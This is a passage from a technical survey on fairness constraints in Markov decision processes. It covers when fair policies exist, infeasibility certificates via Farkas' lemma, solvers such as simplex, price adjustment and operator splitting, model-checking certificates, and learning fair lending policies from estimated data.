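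Deng and colleagues write that their Assumption 4.1 ensures feasibility. Part (a) requires every state to be reachable from every other in a single step, with at least some fixed probability, under both actions. Part (b) requires the optimal fair policy to give every action a minimum probability. Stepwise parity can be met without either part. Part (a) fails in the lending model of Wen and colleagues, where a count of repayments rises by at most one per loan, yet a common approval rate is still fair. Part (b) describes the optimal fair policy, so it can't be used to prove that a fair policy exists.

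For equality of opportunity, if nobody in group β is qualified at some step, the rate is 0/0. Deng and colleagues remark that the rule then holds automatically, so a solution exists even without the positivity assumption. But without it, a lender whose decisions affect who is qualified later could meet the rule by leaving one group with no qualified members. Part (a) prevents this by ensuring that some members of each group are qualified at every step after the first, whatever the lender does.

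Positivity doesn't guarantee a fair pair of policies when the benefit depends on the state. Suppose that at each step a member of group α moves to state 2 with probability 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the action, and a member of group β does so with probability 0.8 or 0.9, so every transition has positive probability. If everyone starts in state 1 and γ = ½, group α spends between 0.05 and 0.1 of its discounted time in state 2 and group β between 0.4 and 0.45, so no pair of policies gives the two groups equal time there.

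### How a guarantee is lost

Return parity is not guaranteed in general, because rewards usually depend on the state. Chi and colleagues prove this with two states that nobody can leave. One gives a reward of c(1 − γ) per step and the other gives nothing. If group α starts in the first and group β in the second, their discounted returns are c and 0 under every policy, even though the groups differ only in where they start. A difference in transitions alone or rewards alone can have the same effect. If the groups have the same start, transitions and rewards, any shared policy gives both the same return.

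A budget can rule out the blanket policies that the guarantee relies on. A cap on loans alone leaves some of them available, since a low enough common rate satisfies it, but the cap can conflict with another requirement that pushes the rate up.

In the earlier example, both groups start in state 1, and group β's attempts to switch there work two times in three. Suppose "switch" now means a place on a training course, and both groups must spend the same share of time on it. Any common rate achieves this. But each group must also spend at least 0.4 of its time in state 2, and the average share of time on the course can be at most 0.55.

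Group β reaches 0.4 only by always switching in state 1 and then staying in state 2, which puts it on the course for 0.6 of its time. Group α can reach 0.4 by spending 0.4 of its time on the course, so the average share is 0.5 and both limits hold. Parity would raise group α's share to 0.6, and the average with it, which breaks the cap, so the limits and parity can each be met separately but not together.

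Requiring a shared policy costs nothing if the benefit depends only on the action, because a common approval rate is already a shared policy. If the benefit is an outcome, the requirement can make equality impossible. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, study this for a single decision with two actions, among people with the same observed features. Let D₁ be the gap between the groups' expected outcomes if everyone gets the course, and D₀ the gap if nobody does. A shared policy that gives the course with probability p leaves a gap of

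pD₁ + (1 − p)D₀.

Some p makes this zero exactly when D₁ and D₀ have opposite signs or one of them is zero.

| Group | Chance of a job without the course | With the course |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Here group α's chance is 0.1 higher than group β's with or without the course, so no shared policy equalises the groups. Separate policies could, since both groups can reach any chance from 0.3 to 0.5. If the course raised group β's chance to 0.7 instead of 0.5, giving it to a random half of each group would give both groups a chance of 0.45.

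The gap under a shared stationary policy changes continuously with the action probabilities, though over many steps it isn't linear in them. So if one shared policy favours group α and another favours group β, some policy between them is fair. If every shared policy favours the same group, no shared policy is fair. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for mixtures of ranking policies. The gap of a mixture is a weighted average of the gaps of its components, so a fair mixture needs components with gaps of opposite signs.

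Some work assumes that a fair policy exists. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates one policy on every subgroup, and its proof assumes an initial policy whose returns already differ by at most ε across subgroups.

### Which differences widen the gap

Chi and colleagues split the return gap between two groups into three parts. Write x(s) for the time a group spends in state s and r̄_β(s) for group β's average reward there under its own policy. On the scale of averages, the gap is exactly

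Σ [ r_α(s,a) − r_β(s,a) ] x_α(s,a)
+ Σ x_α(s) r_β(s,a) [ π_α(a|s) − π_β(a|s) ]
+ Σ [ x_α(s) − x_β(s) ] r̄_β(s).

These sums are the contributions of different rewards, different policies and different time in each state. A difference in start distributions or transitions has its effect through the last one. In the two-group example the rewards are the same, and three pairs of policies from earlier give:

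| Pair of policies | Rewards | Policies | Time in states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always switch, then stay | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Best with equal time in state 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Best with equal reward | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

When the two groups spend equal time in each state, their rewards still differ, because group α sometimes stays in state 1 and earns 1 there while group β always tries to leave. When their rewards are equal, their policies and their time in each state both differ by a lot, and the effects of these differences on reward cancel.

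The paper's theorem replaces each sum with an upper bound on its size, which doesn't account for such cancellations. For the pair with equal time in state 2, the policy term of the bound is 1.2, six times the true gap. So the theorem gives a sufficient condition for the returns to be close, which is that the rewards, the policies and the time spent in each state are all close.

In Chi and colleagues' experiments with film and book recommendations, more frequent alignment of the groups' distributions over states reduced both the gap in returns and the total return.

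### Farkas' lemma as a proof of existence

We can prove that a linear program always has a solution by showing that no infeasibility certificate is possible. Duan, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Fair Federated Learning*, do this for a problem in federated learning, where organisations such as hospitals train a common model without pooling their data. They adjust a trained model that predicts whether each patient is ill. Ill patients must get a positive prediction equally often in both groups, and the model must be equally accurate in every one of K communities. Each decision happens once, so the number of ill patients is fixed and the constraints are linear.

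The variables z are the probabilities of keeping the model's prediction instead of reversing it, one for each community, group and prediction. The fairness rows are Az = b, and slack variables s keep the probabilities at or below 1 through z + s = 1. A certificate would consist of multipliers y₁ for the fairness rows and y₂ for the caps, with

Aᵀy₁ + y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and b·y₁ + 1·y₂ < 0,

where 1 stands for a list of ones. In this problem, b always equals ½A1. Substituting gives

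b·y₁ + 1·y₂ = ½ 1·(Aᵀy₁ + y₂) + ½ 1·y₂ ≥ 0,

so the last condition for a certificate always fails, and a solution exists.

The equation b = ½A1 also shows directly that z = ½ everywhere is a solution. Reversing every prediction with probability ½ turns the model into a coin toss, which finds half of the ill patients in each group and is right half the time in each community. This guarantee therefore also comes from a blanket policy, but only a rate of ½ works in general. For example, predicting that everyone is ill would make the accuracy in each community equal to its share of ill patients, and these shares differ.

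Chi and colleagues apply the lemma to the value program with parity inequalities added, and derive a condition under which the optimal policies are supposed to satisfy return parity. The proof doesn't establish this, because that system always has a solution. Raising all of one group's values by the same amount keeps every inequality true and can close any gap between the groups' values. In their example of two states that nobody can leave, setting v = c for group β satisfies the program, although group β never receives any reward and the true gap in return is still c.

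### What a trivial fair policy is worth

A blanket policy proves that fairness is possible, but it may be a terrible policy. Take the earlier bank, which earns 1 from each loan in good standing, and raise its average loss on a loan in poor standing to 6. With γ = 0.9 as before, let 80% of group α and 40% of group β start in good standing, with equally many people in each group. The bank has to equalise the discounted approval rates:

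| Policy | Approval rate, α | Approval rate, β | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only good standing (unfair) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Best with equal rates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Deny everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve 95% at random | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.04 |

Approving 95% at random loses money because each rejected applicant falls into poor standing, which makes the next loan to them a bad one. The existence theorem covers the last three policies equally, so finding the best fair policy requires solving the linear program.

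The accuracy lost to fairness constraints varies widely between problems. With exact constraints, the method of Duan and colleagues lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.82 for predicting hospital readmissions, from 0.85 to 0.75 for predicting incomes, and from 0.74 to 0.58 for diagnosing skin conditions from images. They also give a formula for the smallest error any fair predictor can have, but its proof divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that is always singular, so the formula gives no usable bound.

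Sometimes every fair rule is useless. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same approval rate among qualified people and the same rate among unqualified people. Suppose noise has made group β's data uninformative. Any rule then approves qualified and unqualified members of group β at the same rate, so equalized odds requires the same for group α, even if its data is excellent. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example of this kind in which the only fair rules ignore the data.

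## How are these programs solved, and how is impossibility shown in practice?

The two-group program for a lender with 10,000 credit records per group has 40,000 variables and 20,001 rows. Its matrix has about 800 million entries, but if each decision can lead to only two next records, at most 160,000 of them are non-zero. Solvers depend on this sparsity and use it in different ways.

### The simplex method as policy iteration

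Take an ordinary MDP that gives every state a positive start probability. Each vertex of its occupancy program has exactly one positive variable per state, so the simplex method always holds a deterministic policy. One step works like this:

1. Solve the linear equations for the values v of the current policy. These are the multipliers on the flow rows.
2. Compute the advantage of every action, r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)v(s′) − v(s).
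3. Stop if no advantage is positive. Otherwise, let the action with the largest advantage replace the current action in its state.

In the basic two-state example, the policy that stays in both states has v = (2, 6). Switching in state 1 has an advantage of ½ × 6 − 2 = 1, and switching in state 2 has an advantage of −5. After the policy changes to switching in state 1, v = (3, 6) and no advantage is positive. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, does the same calculation but changes the action in every state where it finds an improvement.

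In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that both methods are fast when the discount factor is fixed. Suppose there are m states with equal start probabilities and k actions in each. Call the optimal average reward minus the current policy's average reward the gap. By the identity behind complementary slackness, the gap equals the average advantage of the actions that an optimal policy takes, so it is at most the largest advantage M. The action that enters the policy gets a mass of at least (1 − γ)/m, so the step gains at least (1 − γ)M/m. Each step therefore closes at least a fraction (1 − γ)/m of the gap.

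The gap is also the sum of x(s,a)z(s,a) over the m actions of the current policy, where z is the slack under the optimal values. At least one of these actions accounts for 1/m of the gap or more, so its slack is at least gap/m. Any later policy that used the action would have a gap of at least (1 − γ)/m times that slack. Once the gap has shrunk by a factor of m²/(1 − γ), the action can never return. At most m(k − 1) actions can drop out in this way, so the number of steps is at most about

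[m²(k − 1)/(1 − γ)] · ln(m²/(1 − γ)).

For 20 states, two actions and γ = 0.9 this is roughly 33,000, against 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

The bound depends on 1/(1 − γ) but not on rewards or transition probabilities. A discount factor of 1 − 10⁻¹² takes only twelve digits to write down, but it multiplies the bound by a trillion. In 2010, John Fearnley constructed undiscounted MDPs on which policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds. The argument for the bound also fails when a coupling row is added, because the entering variable may then be close to zero.

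### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method keeps every variable positive and approaches the optimum through the inside of the polytope. It replaces the complementary slackness condition by

x(s,a) z(s,a) = τ for every s and a,

solves this approximately together with the flow equations, and then shrinks τ. The gap between the primal and dual objectives is the sum of these products, so it equals τ times the number of variables. With 40,000 variables and τ = 10⁻¹⁰, it is 0.000004.

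Each round solves a linear system with one equation per row. For two groups, this system has one block per group plus one extra row and column, so a solver can factor the blocks separately. A few dozen rounds are usually enough. The worst-case number is polynomial, but it grows with the number of digits in the data.

The method also tends to randomise more than necessary. If several policies tie for best, it ends in the middle of the optimal face, where every action those policies use has positive mass. A lender that wants few random decisions needs a final "crossover" stage, which moves the solution to a vertex.

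### A strongly polynomial algorithm

An algorithm for linear programming is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it uses is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of rows and columns. For decades nobody knew whether such an algorithm existed. OpenAI published one in November 2026, alongside a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls these the two big open problems in optimization. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that a computer has checked the proofs.

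The discount factor γ is one of the numbers in the matrix, so the algorithm is also strongly polynomial for MDPs in which γ varies, with or without cost limits and coupling rows. A polynomial bound can still be large, so the algorithm may be slow on actual programs.

Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that any two vertices of a polytope with n facets in d dimensions are connected by a path of at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but a bound polynomial in n and d remained possible. No such bound holds, as the title of Kalai (2026), *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, states. Therefore, no rule for choosing the next vertex can guarantee that the simplex method takes a polynomial number of steps from every starting vertex of every polytope.

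Ordinary MDPs do not have this problem. If every state has a positive start probability and at least two actions, the occupancy polytope has |S||A| facets in |S||A| − |S| dimensions, so Hirsch's limit is |S|. The limit holds because changing the action in one state at a time leads from any deterministic policy to any other in at most |S| steps. Extra constraints create new vertices that this argument does not cover.

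### One price for two groups

A program with two large blocks and one coupling row is almost two separate problems, and a price w on the coupling row separates them. For any w, the Lagrangian gives an upper bound on the best fair average reward,

B(w) = max [½R_α − wG_α] + max [½R_β + wG_β],

where R is a group's average reward and each maximum runs over that group's policies. Each maximum is an ordinary MDP. The solver needs to hold only one group in memory at a time, and it can use policy iteration or any other fast method for MDPs.

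The solutions also give the gap G_α − G_β, which determines how to adjust the price. If the gap is positive, group α gets too much of the benefit and w should rise. If it is negative, w should fall. In the feasible example where group β's switches succeed two times in three, this gives:

| Price w | Best policy for α in state 1 | G_α | G_β | Gap | Bound B(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always switch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
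| 0.25 | always switch | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.325 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0 or 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 or 0.1 | 1.30 |
| 0.75 | never switch | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.40 |

With a single multiplier w, the search doesn't need small steps. Each pair of policies gives a straight line in w, its average reward minus w times its gap, and B(w) is the height of the highest line at w. The pair found at w = 0 gives 1.35 − 0.1w, and the pair found at w = 0.75 gives 1.10 + 0.4w. These lines cross at w = 0.5, at a height of 1.30. Solving the two MDPs at w = 0.5 finds no pair above 1.30, so the search ends after three rounds. Wolfe and Dantzig applied this decomposition idea to MDPs with very many actions.

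At w = 0.5, always switching and never switching are equally good for group α, but neither resulting pair of group policies satisfies parity. The last step is to mix the two pairs. If the first pair has weight b, the mixture's gap is 0.1b − 0.4(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0.8. The mixture then earns 0.8 × 1.35 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 1.30, which equals the bound, so it is optimal.

The weights apply to the occupancies, not to the action probabilities. Luo and Pappas's formula converts the weights into a switching probability of ⅔ for group α, which matches the parity solution found earlier. Using 0.8 instead would put group α in state 2 for 0.444 of the time and break parity.

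When there are many coupling rows, each with its own price, a simpler rule is to change each price by a step size times the violation of its row. This first-order method uses only slopes and never solves a large system for all the prices at once. Grontas and colleagues use it as a benchmark for their own algorithm, with a step size of 10/(k + 1) in round k, the fastest of those they tried. The policies themselves need not settle (group α's would keep jumping between the two extremes), but the average of the occupancies over all rounds converges to a solution. The step size matters a great deal. With steps of 1/(k + 1), the price in the example would take 83 rounds to pass 0.5, because it would rise by 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …).

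### When the price never settles

In the earlier infeasible example, group β's share of time in state 2 exceeds group α's by at least 1/6 under every pair of policies. Each update therefore lowers w by at least 1/6 of the step size, and because the step sizes sum to infinity, w falls without limit.

With the usual rewards of 1 and 3, the upper bound on what a fair pair of policies can earn is B(w) = 0.917 − |w|/6 for every w below −4, so it falls as w decreases. At w = −6 it is −0.083. No reward in the example is negative, so a fair pair would earn at least 0. The negative bound therefore proves that no fair pair exists.

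As |w| grows, the rewards matter less and less compared with the price. Dividing the two groups' values by |w| gives lists that approach v_α = (1, 2) and v_β = (0, −4/3), the infeasibility certificate for this example. Once |w| becomes suspiciously large, a solver can drop the rewards, solve both MDPs with only the benefit priced at w = −1, and check whether the two values add up to a negative number. This check is necessary because a large |w| doesn't prove infeasibility by itself. When the groups' intervals only touch, every sufficiently low price is optimal even though a fair pair exists.

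### Operator splitting

Grontas and colleagues avoid prices. Their algorithm treats the dynamics and the requirements as two convex sets and looks for a point that lies in both. Let D be the set of occupancies and C the set of points that satisfy the requirements. The algorithm keeps a running point u with one entry per state and action, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the point d in D that maximises reward minus a penalty for its squared distance from u.
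2. Find the point z in C nearest to 2d − u.
3. Replace u by u + z − d.

The first step is an MDP with a quadratic penalty, and a variant of policy iteration solves it. The matrix in its linear system never changes, so the computer factors it only once. The second step takes little computation if there are few requirements, because its dual has one variable per requirement.

If some policy meets the requirements, d and z converge to the same optimal occupancy, and u converges too. If no policy does, d and z can't become equal, so u keeps changing by z − d every round. Grontas and colleagues prove that the change per round converges to −δ, where δ is the shortest vector from a point of C to a point of D.

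The nearest-point argument that proves Farkas' lemma also shows that a plane perpendicular to δ separates the two sets. The smallest value of δ·d over all occupancies d exceeds the largest value of δ·z over all z in C by |δ|², which is positive.

In the infeasible two-group example, δ is −1/24 on group α's two entries for state 2, 1/24 on group β's and zero elsewhere. For every pair of policies,

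δ·x = (G_β − G_α)/24 ≥ 1/144,

while δ·z = 0 for every point with equal time in state 2. So δ is a multiple of the coupling row, with the sign that the price had.

The vector δ is also the shortest shift that makes C touch D. Here it changes the requirement G_β − G_α = 0 into G_β − G_α = 1/6, so 1/6 is the smallest tolerance that works. When the requirements are linear, d converges to the best policy for the relaxed problem, which here is the pair with an average reward of 0.92.

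"Smallest" refers to straight-line distance between lists of occupancies, which may not be what a decision maker cares about. A bank might prefer to raise its capital limit by a lot before it allows any gap between groups. A linear program can reflect that preference by including a slack variable for each requirement and minimising the sum of the slacks, weighted by how much the bank minds each violation.

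### Size, speed and an impossible route

The paper's speed test uses random MDPs with ten actions per state, γ = 0.95 and ten cost limits. Gurobi, the commercial solver, ran an interior-point method and two simplex methods at the same time and stopped when any of them finished. When half of all states can follow each action, the average times in seconds were:

| States | Variables | Operator splitting | Gurobi | Price adjustment |
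|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 4.98 | 118.15 | 30.54 |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 10.58 | 756.65 | 86.28 |

Operator splitting was about 70 times as fast as Gurobi on the largest program, although its objective was 1–5% worse in these tests. The speed advantage depends on what share of the states can follow each action. When only one state in twenty could, Gurobi took 72 seconds for 5,000 states and operator splitting took 12. In a lending model where a record has two possible successors, the matrix is far sparser, so these tests don't show which method would be faster.

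The infeasible cases come from a problem in which a robot must travel from the top left to the bottom right corner of a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles. Each move has a 0.05 probability of going to a random neighbouring cell. One limit caps the discounted share of time before arrival, which is 1 if the robot never arrives and 0.396 on the quickest route when obstacles are ignored. The other caps the share of time spent on obstacles.

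| Limit on time before arrival | Limit on time at obstacles | Feasible? | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | yes | reaches the destination |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | yes | takes a longer, safer route |
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | no | avoids obstacles, and goes to the destination only if already close |
| 0.6 | 0.00002 | no | appears to choose at random between a risky route and wandering in a safe area |

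The last two policies come from relaxed problems, so they can't be treated as solutions to the original problem. The second is a compromise between two limits that no policy can meet at the same time, and a designer who saw only the policy might mistake it for a malfunction.

The algorithm classifies a problem as infeasible when d has almost stopped changing but still breaks a limit. It doesn't use the changes in u because they can stall at one value for many rounds before they reach their true limit. The result also depends on tolerances. The default for breaking a limit is 0.0001, five times the stricter obstacle limit, and the researchers used smaller tolerances for difficult cases. To turn the numerical answer into a proof, one can find the smallest δ·d over all occupancies for the computed δ, by solving one ordinary MDP exactly, and check that it exceeds the largest δ·z over C.

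### Certificates in model checking

Software engineers have the same need for proof when they verify systems with random behavior, such as network protocols. A probabilistic model checker takes an MDP and a claim, such as that the system reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 under every policy, and reports whether the claim is true. Model checkers have had bugs, so a user may want evidence for the result that a separate, simpler program can check.

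Discounted benefits are also probabilities of this kind, because 1 − γ can be interpreted as the chance that the process stops after each step.

Funke and colleagues derive certificates for four types of claim about the probability of reaching a goal. They assume that under every policy the system eventually ends in either the goal or a failure state. A claim about all policies needs one number per state, as in the value program. For "every policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ", the numbers must satisfy

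z(s) ≤ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) z(s′) for every state s and action a,

with z = 1 at the goal, z = 0 at failure and z ≥ λ at the start. For "at most λ", both inequalities point the other way. A claim that some policy exists needs one number per state and action, as in the occupancy program.

A certificate can be a list of 10,000 numbers, which is enough to prove a claim but doesn't explain why it is true. A witnessing subsystem is meant to help explain it. The subsystem keeps some of the states, redirects every transition to the other states into failure, and still reaches the goal with probability at least λ. The states where a non-negative certificate is positive always form a witnessing subsystem, and every witnessing subsystem comes from some certificate in this way.

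Suppose a system moves from its start to state A with probability 0.6, to state B with probability 0.3, and otherwise to failure, and that A and B both lead to the goal. The claim that the system reaches the goal with probability at least 0.5 has the certificate z = 0.6 at the start, 1 at A and 0 at B. B can have the value 0 because the claim can be proved without it. Similarly, in the earlier parity example, which combined a capital limit with equal time in state 2, group α's values were all zero because the contradiction didn't depend on how group α moves between states.

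The smallest witnessing subsystem corresponds to a vertex with the most zeros in the set of certificates. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a witnessing subsystem with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even if there are no actions to choose and the system never returns to a state. Their proof encodes the problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other. If the system branches like a tree, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

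Their heuristic solves a linear program that minimises the sum of the certificate's entries, and then solves it again with each entry weighted by the inverse of its previous value. Small entries get large weights, so the second solution tends to set them to zero. Further rounds helped little. On a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states and a protocol for anonymous web browsing, the heuristic took about the same time whatever λ was, while an existing tool, COMICS, slowed down as λ rose. The exact search for the smallest subsystem reached the 30-minute time limit on almost every instance.

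### Several goals at once

The 2024 paper by Baier and colleagues extends these certificates to several targets, which is the case closest to a clash between fairness requirements. A certificate that no policy meets all the targets has a weight for each target and a value for each state. The algorithm searches for a certificate that the targets are achievable and, if there is none, for a certificate that they aren't, so it solves at most two linear programs. A policy alone would be less convenient evidence that the targets are achievable, since a checker would first have to compute the probabilities it produces.

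These are the results for some of the larger models, for claims that every policy meets at least one of several bounds:

| Model | States | State–action pairs | Seconds to build the program | Seconds to find the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning network addresses | 12,881 | 37,891 | 72.3 | 0.05 |
| Client–server protocol | 10,610 | 33,493 | 8.9 | 0.05 |
| FireWire protocol | 14,727 | 24,229 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
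| Dining philosophers | 9,440 | 35,464 | 6.2 | 1.3 |

The Python prototype took much longer to build the program than to solve it. Storm, an established model checker, verified most of the claims in less than 0.1 seconds, but without certificates. Witnesses varied widely in usefulness. In the network address model, about 29 states were enough, or 0.2% of the total. In the FireWire model, the best subsystems contained between 2% and 100% of the states, depending on the bounds.

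*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers claims about endless runs, such as "the system visits a safe state infinitely often". An ω-regular property is one that a finite automaton can recognise by reading an infinite run. The method attaches the automata to the MDP, finds the maximal sets of states in which the system can remain forever, and works out which properties can hold in each. It then merges each set into a single state, which reduces the problem to one about reaching goals. Every stage has its own certificate. For example, the certificate that all the states in a set can reach each other consists of two whole numbers per state.

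On 167 models, certifying the sets alone added less than 25% to the running time in about 88% of cases. The outliers had either more than 15 million states or very many sets. Certifying 165 complete claims often at most doubled the running time, though a few cases were much slower. All calculations used exact fractions, and every certificate passed its check. Funke and colleagues instead used floating-point arithmetic, and a model checker found deviations in fewer than 0.5% of instances, all below 10⁻⁸.

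Deciding whether the system can satisfy several of these properties at once within one set is NP-complete, so short proofs of impossibility are unlikely to exist in general. The certificates grow exponentially with the number of properties.

For a single goal, the fixed-point certificates that Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues published in 2025 are an alternative to Farkas certificates. They use the Bellman equation directly to bound the best probability in every state, whereas a standard Farkas certificate bounds it only in the starting state. On 72 single-goal problems, a tool for fixed-point certificates was faster than the tool by Baier and colleagues, because it runs policy iteration once and doesn't have to compute the flows afterwards. But fixed-point certificates don't apply to several goals at once, so they can't prove that parity and a capital limit conflict when each is achievable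 alone.

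## What happens when the model is estimated from data?

A lender doesn't know its applicants' transition probabilities, so it has to estimate them from its records, usually by calculating what share of the applicants in state s who received action a then moved to state s′. Every coefficient in the flow equations that depends on these probabilities then contains some error.

### Why exact equality is fragile

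Estimation errors matter most when the ranges two groups can reach barely overlap. In the two-state system with γ = 0.6, suppose group α starts in state 1, group β starts in state 2, and each attempt to change state succeeds with probability 2/3. Group α can spend at most ½ of its discounted time in state 2, and group β must spend at least ½ there, so the two groups can spend equal time in state 2 only if both spend exactly ½.

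If attempts succeed with probability p in group α and q in group β, the two limits are

0.6p / (0.4 + 0.6p) and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q),

and the ranges meet only if pq is at least 4/9. Suppose the lender watches 300 attempts in each group and sees 192 successes instead of the expected 200. Both estimates are then 0.64, group α's range ends at 0.490, group β's starts at 0.510, and the program is infeasible. Errors in either direction are about equally likely, so roughly half of all data sets give an infeasible program. With a hundred times as much data the typical gap is ten times smaller, but the chance of infeasibility is still about half.

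When the ranges overlap comfortably, the estimated program has a solution, but its policies aren't exactly fair. In the earlier example with γ = ½, group β's attempts to reach state 2 succeed two times in three. If the lender estimates this probability as 0.7, the program chooses policies that are predicted to keep both groups in state 2 for 0.412 of the time. Group α does spend that much time there, but group β spends only 0.4.

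A wide gap between the ranges remains even after allowing for estimation error. In the earlier infeasible example, group β's attempts to leave state 2 succeed half the time. A lender that sees 50 successes in 100 attempts can be about 95% confident that the true rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it is, group β must spend at least 0.625 of its time in state 2, while group α can spend at most ½ of its time there, however often its attempts succeed. The lender can therefore be about 95% confident that no fair pair exists.

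### A tolerance that keeps the best fair policy

Deng and colleagues study a lender that learns over many episodes of H steps, with new applicants in each. Before episode k, the lender updates its estimates and solves the finite-horizon program with three changes.

The first is a tolerance on the gap in approval rates at each step. An empty feasible set isn't the danger here, because approving everyone gives equal rates in any model. The danger is that exact equality in the estimated model would exclude the policy that is best and fair in the real one. The tolerance is the sum over both groups of

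H √(2S·L / N),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/k. S is the number of states, L is a logarithmic factor, and N counts how often the lender has tried the rarest combination of state and decision in that group. With high probability, this is wide enough to keep the best fair policy feasible in every episode.

The second change adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each combination, and the bonus is proportional to one over the square root of the combination's count. This makes rarely tried decisions look better than the data suggest, so the lender tries them. It also makes the estimated value of the best fair policy at least as high as its true value. The program picks a policy whose estimated value is at least as high as that estimate, so the chosen policy's true value can fall short of the best fair policy's by at most the amount the program overestimates the chosen policy. This overestimate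 shrinks as the counts grow.

The third change is the floor of k^(−1/3) on approval probabilities, which determines how fast the lender learns. After k episodes, the lender has tried every combination at least about k × k^(−1/3) = k^(2/3) times. Estimation errors shrink roughly as one over the square root of this count, which is k^(−1/3). The proof needs the same floor for denials, since the rarest combination may be a denial.

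By their theorems, with high probability and from some episode onwards, the reward lost per step and the average gap in approval rates are both at most a constant times k^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Halving either bound takes eight times as many episodes.

The result depends on the paper's Assumption 4.1. Part (a) requires every transition to have probability at least C. With S states, C can't exceed 1/S, so the bound's factor of 1/√C is at least 100 for 10,000 states. Part (b) sets a minimum probability for every decision under the best fair policy, so the falling floor eventually stops excluding that policy. The lender's training data must also include whether each applicant was qualified.

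Equality of opportunity needs a wider tolerance, because the lender must also estimate how many people are qualified. The formula for this tolerance divides by roughly the square of the smallest estimated probability that an applicant is qualified at the next step. If that probability is 0.1, the tolerance is about 300 times as wide as the one for approval rates.

### The credit-score study

Deng and colleagues tested the method on their credit-score simulation, whose two groups are non-Hispanic White and Black people. The starting scores and the repayment rates at each of the five score levels come from the FICO data, while the researchers chose how scores change over the eight steps. They also set different lender rewards for the two groups. In one group, a loan to a qualified applicant earns 0.1 times the score and a loan to an unqualified one loses 0.9 times the score. In the other group,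 the gain is 0.9 times the score and the loss is 0.1 times the score.

The lender updated its policy 16 times, after 8, 16, 32 and so on up to 262,144 episodes. The researchers evaluated each policy on 8,000 further episodes and repeated every experiment five times to get confidence intervals.

They compared the method with a lender under no fairness requirement and with one penalized in proportion to the squared gap. At a given level of reward, their method had smaller gaps than either lender, for both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, and much narrower confidence bands. They plot these comparisons but don't state the size of the advantage.

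A squared penalty barely discourages small gaps. In the example with equal time in state 2, a gap of u raises the average reward by u/2, so with a penalty of λu² the gap that maximizes the penalized reward is 1/(4λ). This gap is positive for every finite λ, and reducing it to 0.01 takes λ = 25.

The theoretical tolerance is too wide to exclude anything at this scale. Suppose each episode supplied one person per group. With ten states (five scores, qualified or not) and two decisions, the rarest combination of state and decision would have at most about 105,000 observations after 262,144 episodes. The formula then gives a tolerance above 1.5, but two approval rates can't differ by more than 1. A tolerance of 0.05 would require at least a thousand people per group in every episode.

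### Staying within the limit while learning

Deng and colleagues allow unfair policies early on, as long as the violations fade, but this doesn't help applicants in the early episodes. Satija and colleagues keep the gap within ε in every episode, with high probability, but they need a fair policy to start from. The lender must know both a policy whose gap is at most some ε₀ smaller than ε and the value of ε₀. This requirement is the learning version of strict feasibility. Satija and colleagues point out that without such a policy, a learner can't rule out unfairness in its first episode.

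A lender can start by approving everyone, with ε₀ = 0. It uses this policy until its estimates are good enough, and then considers only policies that pass a cautious test. The test bounds how far group α's benefit could exceed group β's by using a high estimate for α and a low one for β, and is then repeated with the groups swapped. Among the policies that pass both times, the lender uses a linear program to pick the one with the highest optimistic reward.

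But a lender that approves everyone learns nothing about denials. The estimated effects of denials start out extremely uncertain, so at first only policies that deny very rarely can pass the test.

In their lending simulation, this method had close to zero violations of the fairness limit whether the better-off group made up 90%, 50% or 10% of applicants. The obvious alternative, solving the linear program as if the estimates were exact, lost little reward but broke the limit many times.

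*Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to several reward functions at once, such as clicks and long-term engagement in a recommender system. The starting policy must have a gap of at most ε₀ in every task. The bound on lost reward has two terms. The first is proportional to 1/(ε − ε₀) and grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The second is proportional to 1/(ε − ε₀)² when ε − ε₀ is below 1, and doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

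Its first experiment uses a simulated river with seven states and two groups of swimmers. One task rewards reaching the far end, and the other rewards passing the third state. A learner that enforced fairness only in the first task had large gaps in the second, although the tasks are closely related. When simulated robots ran forwards and backwards, enforcing fairness in both tasks cut the larger of the two gaps by 17% to 58% across six pairs of robots, compared with a method that alternated between the tasks. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the robots, whose states are continuous.

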